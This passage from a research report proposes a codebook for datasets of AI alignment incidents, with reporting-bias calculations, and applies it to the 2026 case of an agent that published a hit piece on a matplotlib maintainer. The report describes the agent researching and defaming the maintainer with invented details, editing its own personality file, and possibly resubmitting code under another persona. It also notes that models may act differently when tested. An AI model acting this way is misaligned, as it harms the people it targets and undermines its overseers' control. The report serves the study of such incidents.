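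The experiment can't show how much this matters in ordinary use. If logs show that agents lose the prohibition in 5% of real sessions, and the experimental rates apply there, the overall deletion rate is

0.95 × 1.2% + 0.05 × 4.8% = 1.38%

Without any lost context, the deletion rate would be 1.2%, so lost context accounts for only about 13% of deletions. The experimental rates may not apply, though. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and that researchers sometimes design tasks in ways that encourage bad behaviour.

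Experiments can also distinguish between explanations when a rollout can't. Dafoe and Lyall list several ways phones could actually increase violence, including easier coordination, stronger grievances and more effective divisive appeals. A new agent framework could similarly increase failures through wider permissions or longer sessions. If a rollout changes both at once, it shows only their combined effect, but an experiment can change one at a time.

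### How different reporting would have to be

Researchers can test a claimed cause under several assumptions about reporting, as with the Observatory's 4.9-fold rise. Suppose a dataset has 40 incidents from 1 million sessions with an old model and 120 from 1.5 million sessions with its replacement. The recorded rate has doubled, from 40 to 80 incidents per million sessions. The table divides this ratio by different assumed changes in the reporting rate.

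| Chance that a failure enters the dataset, new model relative to old | New model's failure rate relative to old | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.9 |
| 1.25 times as high | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| 1.5 times as high | 1.3 | 0.9 to 1.9 |
| Twice as high | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.4 |

A twofold difference in reporting would explain the whole increase. Even a 1.4-fold difference would be enough for the interval, which allows for chance, to include no increase. For the developers' and consumers' models, the recorded difference and the difference in reporting were both tenfold.

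Researchers could help show which row is realistic by surveying people who had lost files to each model and asking whether they posted about it. If 2% of those affected by the old model and 3.4% of those affected by the new one had posted, the new model's affected users would be 1.7 times as likely to report a failure, and its failure rate would be only about 1.2 times the old model's. The survey would miss people who never noticed a failure, so it could not settle a claim about covert behaviour.

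The two groups may also differ in ways unrelated to reporting, such as how difficult their tasks are. Dafoe and Lyall describe a check that compares an estimate before and after adjustment for measured differences. Suppose a new framework appears to add 6 failures per 10,000 sessions before adjustment for task and user experience, and 4.5 after. The adjustment removed 1.5, so unmeasured differences would have to remove three times as much (4.5 ÷ 1.5) to explain the rest. This is reassuring if task and experience are the most important differences, but not if the researchers had no data on a larger one, such as permissions.

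A harsher check fills in missing data with the worst possible values. Suppose researchers sample 1,000 sessions with each model, but 100 logs are missing for each. The remaining logs show 30 failures by the old model and 60 by the new one. If the old model failed in all 100 of its missing sessions and the new model failed in none, the old model would have failed 130 times and the new one 60. The researchers could rule out such a reversal within the sample only if fewer than 30 of the old model's logs were missing. When failures are rare, even a small share of missing sessions can outweigh the difference researchers want to explain.

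## A codebook for alignment failures, applied to one case

Analysts can test rival explanations, or account for changes in reporting, only if coders recorded the relevant facts about each incident. The codebook below is a proposal for recording them. No project uses the whole codebook, but much of it comes from existing datasets. The last column of the first two tables shows which parts.

In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) proposed a longer list of 30 fields. They found that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC had no core field for a system's version or for an incident's severity or causes. Their list fills those gaps and has eight fields for different kinds of harm. It has no field for the instructions a system was working under, which coders need to judge misalignment.

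### Five linked tables

| Table | One row for each | Main contents | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Source document | Link, publication date, original informant, search that found it, status (such as "retracted") | Partly: AI Incident Database |
| Incidents | Event | Permanent number, short description, links to reports and to incidents with the same cause | AI Incident Database, Agent Incident Registry |
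| Systems | System version | Developer, model, product, release date | Partly: AI Incident Database |
| Codings | Answer by one coder to one field | Answer, supporting passage, coder, date, codebook version | Mostly new |
| Releases | Numbered copy of the dataset | Extraction date, rows changed and the reason | UCDP |

When new evidence arrives, coders add a row to the codings table and leave the old one in place.

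Two rules come from the Agent Incident Registry. Kumar and colleagues never reassign an incident's number, and they keep a separate list of leads for which they can't open any source. That list held 52 entries in September 2026.

### Fifteen fields

| Field and question | Allowed answers | Evidence required | If in doubt | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Date: when did the system act? | Earliest and latest possible day | A log, timestamp or dated account | Widen the range | UCDP |
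| 2. System: what acted? | Exact version, model, product, company, or only "an AI agent" | A log, an admission or a visible interface | Choose the less specific level | Partly: Observatory |
| 3. Setting: was it a test? | Closed test, test that reached outsiders, ordinary use, unknown | A statement by whoever ran the system, or proof of effects on outsiders | Unknown | Partly: Observatory |
| 4. Instructions: what had the user, operator, developer and owner of the affected system each said about this act? | Required it, allowed it, forbade it, conflicting, nothing, unknown | The wording in force at the time | Unknown | New |
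| 5. Direction: did a person order or approve the act? | Ordered, approved, neither, unknown | Messages from before the act | Unknown, with any claim noted beside it | Partly: Agent Incident Registry |
| 6. Permissions: what could the system do without asking? | Read, write, publish, spend, change its own instructions | Its settings, or the act itself | List only the permissions it used | Agent Incident Registry |
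| 7. Action: what did the system do? | One sentence that leaves out motive | A transcript, a log or the result of the act | Leave out the doubtful part | Observatory |
| 8. Departure: how far did it depart from its instructions? | Not at all, one act, several steps, unclear | Fields 4 and 7 together | Unclear | Partly: Observatory |
| 9. Concealment: did it hide anything? | None found, false statement, steps to hide, unknown | A record that contradicts what the system reported | Unknown; "none found" requires the complete exchange | Partly: Observatory |
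| 10. Discovery: who noticed first? | User, operator, outsider, developer, monitoring software, unknown | The earliest dated account | Unknown | Partly: Agent Incident Registry |
| 11. Harm: what kind, and how bad? | The kind, plus a level: none, routine repair, non-routine repair, severe, widespread and lasting | An account by the person harmed, or a record of the damage | Give a low and a high level | AI Incident Database (kind), Observatory (level) |
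| 12. Ending: what stopped it? | Built-in safeguard, user or operator, outsider, the system itself, nothing, unknown | A log or dated account | Unknown | Partly: Agent Incident Registry |
| 13. Explanations: what could account for the act? | Supported, possible or ruled out, for each rival | A passage for every "supported" or "ruled out" | Possible | Partly: Global Terrorism Database |
| 14. Evidence: how good is the record of the act? | Claim alone, partial record, complete record, log or admission | The reports themselves | Choose the lower level | Partly: Observatory |
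| 15. Core: does it meet the fixed definition for trends? | Yes, doubtful, no | Fields 3, 4, 7 and 14 | Doubtful | Partly: UCDP |

Few reports list everything an agent could do, but coders can infer some of it from what the agent did. An agent that published a post, for example, must have been able to publish. Coders can therefore enter something under the rule for permissions, although the list will usually be incomplete.

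The explanations field covers the six causes given earlier for a deleted file, such as a misread instruction or the operator's prompt. It adds two more, a person ordering the act and a person posing as the AI system.

### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, and maintainer Scott Shambaugh turned it down. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires a person who understands the change to be involved in any new code. Willison (2026) notes in *12th February 2026* that the project had also labelled the task a "Good first issue" to give new programmers practice.

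The agent looked up Shambaugh's past work and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, speculated about his motives and included some invented details. The agent linked to the post from the discussion of its code, later apologised, and continued to offer code to other projects.

Shambaugh's third post, which the AI Incident Database has copied, uses GitHub's public record to reconstruct the timing. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours starting on Tuesday evening. The attack appeared eight hours in, which puts it early on Wednesday 11 February.

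About six days later, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the AI Incident Database's copy of Shambaugh's fourth post, includes the operator's statement and Shambaugh's analysis. The operator had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and usually left it to answer comments alone. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and released SOUL.md, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality.

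The table shows how one coder might fill in the 15 fields before and after that statement.

| Field | Before the statement | After the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 11 February 2026 | No change |
| System | Product: OpenClaw | Product: OpenClaw, running several unnamed models from several companies |
| Setting | Ordinary use | No change |
| Instructions | Unknown | Unknown, but an undated file contains conflicting instructions from the operator |
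| Direction | Unknown | Unknown, but the operator denies it |
| Permissions | Publish posts, submit code, comment | Also schedule its own tasks and change its own instructions |
| Action | Researched a maintainer and published a post attacking his motives | No change |
| Departure | Unclear | No change |
| Concealment | Unknown | No change |
| Discovery | Outsider (the maintainer) | No change |
| Harm | Reputational, from routine to non-routine repair | No change |
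| Ending | Nothing stopped the post | No change |
| Explanations | Operator's prompt, operator's order, human impostor and different goal all possible | Operator's prompt supported, the others still possible |
| Evidence | Complete record of the post | No change |
| Core | No | No change |

The statement changes five entries. It makes the operator's prompt a more likely cause, but it doesn't settle whether the agent departed from its instructions.

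The case falls outside the core definition suggested earlier, which requires an AI system to act on a real system without permission from that system's owner. This agent published its attack on a website that its operator had told it to run. The Observatory's highest-scoring incident would therefore stay in the wider collection but not count toward the trend. This is a drawback of a narrow core definition, and a project mainly interested in agents that harass people would need a different one.

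### Where careful coders could differ

Departure from instructions is the hardest field to code. The agent's instructions in SOUL.md include "Don't stand down" and pushing back when necessary, but also "Don't be an asshole", under "The Only Real Rule". One coder could decide that the attack broke that rule, while another could decide that the agent pushed back as instructed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the agent acted outside both its system prompt and its deployer's intentions, which is a stronger conclusion than SOUL.md supports.

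It is also unclear which lines were in effect on 11 February. The agent could edit the file, and the operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" appeared in it. The proposed rule requires the wording from the time of the act, so the coder has to enter "unknown" for the instructions and "unclear" for whether the agent departed from them.

Coders could also disagree about whether a person directed the attack. One line of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". It comes between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not". The coder should quote the line as it stands. Atherton and McGregor already forbid editors to silently rewrite a source when converting it to clean text. A language model asked to tidy this statement might well add the missing word.

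Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. He points out that the agent researched and wrote two posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could. This speed is good evidence that software wrote the text, but the operator could have messaged the agent at any time during the 59 hours, and nobody has published any such messages. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged" agent and notes that people had been posing as AI on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

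The 75% is also not the probability that the agent was misaligned, because it includes cases where the operator wrote a combative personality file and the agent behaved accordingly, as well as cases where the agent edited the file to make it more combative. Shambaugh thinks what happened was somewhere between the two. A coder should record the odds as Shambaugh's opinion and leave the direction field at "unknown".

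Whether a coder records concealment may depend on which reports they read. According to the appendix by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, some posts on X emphasised that the agent had resubmitted its code under a different persona, so a coder who read only the posts on X might enter "steps to hide". Shambaugh's four posts don't mention the resubmission, so a coder who read only those would have no reason to. The Observatory gave the case its highest score for scheming, even though the agent published the attack openly and linked it to itself. It lists the case under strategic misalignment, which doesn't require covert behaviour.

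"Ordinary use" is the better answer for the setting, because the maintainers had not agreed to take part in the project and the isolated machine on which the agent ran protected only the operator's own data. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment", and the Observatory excludes experiments from its count. The codebook should therefore say that a project does not count as a test just because someone calls it an experiment.

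The harm to Shambaugh could count as needing routine or non-routine repair, so the coder gives both levels. He wrote that he could handle a blog post, but he also spent hours writing a reply and later estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent. The AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* also lists matplotlib's users among the harmed parties, which is hard to justify because the project never accepted the code.

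### What the score of 8 leaves out

The six posts that the Observatory merged for this case date from 12 to 15 February, before the operator came forward. The score of 8 therefore reflects the evidence available at that point. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used the operator's statement only in their later discussion of the case.

If the operator's denial turned out to be false, the Observatory's scoring prompt would treat the attack as deliberate misuse. The score would fall from 8 to 0 or 1, unless the agent had gone beyond what the operator asked for. In the proposed codebook, the discovery would change the answers on instructions, direction, departure and explanations. The date, action and harm would stay the same, and the case would remain useful to someone studying harassment by AI agents.

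The reports table should keep Ars Technica's article on the attack with the status "retracted", so that nobody adds it again as a new source. The article contained quotations that Shambaugh never wrote, and Ars Technica withdrew it and admitted that an AI tool had generated them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* has six reports attached, and at least two of them are Shambaugh's own posts. Nearly all the information about the case comes from Shambaugh, the operator, the agent and GitHub's public record, however many articles exist.

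### Running the project

The operating plan is also a proposal, except where it names an existing practice.

The team first pilots the codebook on about 60 incidents, then tests the revised rules on 60 new ones. A pilot that included the matplotlib case would have shown that the instructions field needs "conflicting" as an answer. If coders still disagree about a field after the second round, the team should split it into narrower questions or drop it.

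After the pilot, one person codes every incident, and a second independently codes the borderline ones and a random tenth of the rest. An incident is borderline if the first coder enters "unknown" for direction, "unclear" for departure or "doubtful" for core, or finds only a partial record. Suppose a month brings 300 incidents, of which 90 are borderline. The second coder then codes those 90 and 21 of the other 210, which brings the total to 411 codings. At 20 minutes each, these take 137 hours, so the two coders together do slightly less than one full-time job.

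The agreement scores then need weighting. Suppose the coders agree about harm in 63 of the 90 borderline incidents and 20 of the 21 clear ones. That is 75% of the incidents they both coded. But each of the 21 clear incidents represents ten, so the estimate for the whole month is (63 + 200) ÷ 300, or 88%. Each release should give the weighted figure for every field, with separate figures for borderline and clear incidents.

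If a language model does the first coding, people need to code a fresh random sample every month without seeing the model's answers. The team should draw each sample after settling on the model and the prompt, and never use it to improve that prompt. MIT's planned test set follows the same principle.

Atherton and McGregor already tell editors to open the source before relying on a quotation, date or link that an AI tool supplies. The Ars Technica article shows why. Shambaugh's site blocks AI tools, and he suspects that a chatbot invented the quotations when it could not open the page. A model coder should be allowed to answer "source unavailable", in addition to having its quotations checked automatically.

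Anyone described in a record should be able to challenge it. There is little existing practice to follow. Kumar and colleagues planned a correction process independent of their employer, but it was not running when they froze their data. Under the proposal, someone who did not code the incident decides each challenge within 30 days and publishes the reason. The AI Incident Database's guide lets editors remove an incident if later reporting undermines the evidence that AI was involved. It would be better to keep the number and mark the incident "withdrawn", so that people who cited it can find out what happened.

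The channel must also handle anonymous evidence. Shambaugh asked anyone claiming to run the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Other projects could copy this easy check, which proves control of an account but can't prove that the person's story is true. The operator of MJ Rathbun showed control by publishing the statement on the agent's blog, but the only support for the denial is still the operator's own word.

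The AI Incident Database has a sensible rule for people named in reports. Editors first record the harmed party as a class, such as "software maintainers", and add a name only if the person is central to the event or has chosen to speak publicly. Shambaugh meets both conditions. The operator chose to stay anonymous, and Shambaugh withheld the clues he had found to the operator's location. A dataset should also withhold such clues and leave out links to other people's attempts to identify the operator.

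Two further privacy rules are new. First, the public file should describe an attack without repeating its accusations. Shambaugh worried that an employer's AI tool might find the agent's post and treat it as true, and a dataset that reprinted the claims would make that more likely. Second, links to private people's posts belong in a restricted file. The Observatory removes usernames, but its paper links to individual posts on X, and each link leads back to the author's account.

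### A version for small teams

A team that can code only about half the fields should keep eight: date, system, setting, instructions, direction, action, harm and evidence. Without the others, it can't make certain claims.

| Dropped field | What the team can no longer claim |
|---|---|
| Permissions | That agents with wider access do more harm |
| Departure | That agents are taking more steps to get round prohibitions |
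| Concealment | Anything about the frequency of covert behaviour or scheming |
| Discovery | That a rise did or didn't come from better monitoring |
| Ending | That near misses are rising, or that safeguards stop more of them |
| Explanations | That a given share of incidents had a particular cause |
| Core | Nothing, because software can work it out from the fields that remain |

The team could still count, by product and month, the acts that somebody had clearly forbidden, and show how much harm those acts did. In the matplotlib case, the short record would show that an OpenClaw agent in ordinary use published an attack on a maintainer, and that nobody knows whether a person ordered it.

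The full reports table should stay, because it takes little work to keep and lets a later team fill in the missing fields. If coding eight fields for every incident is still too much work, the team should code a random third of the incidents and keep the double coding. The team can calculate how much a smaller sample widens the margin of error, but not how much a single coder's habits have shifted the count.
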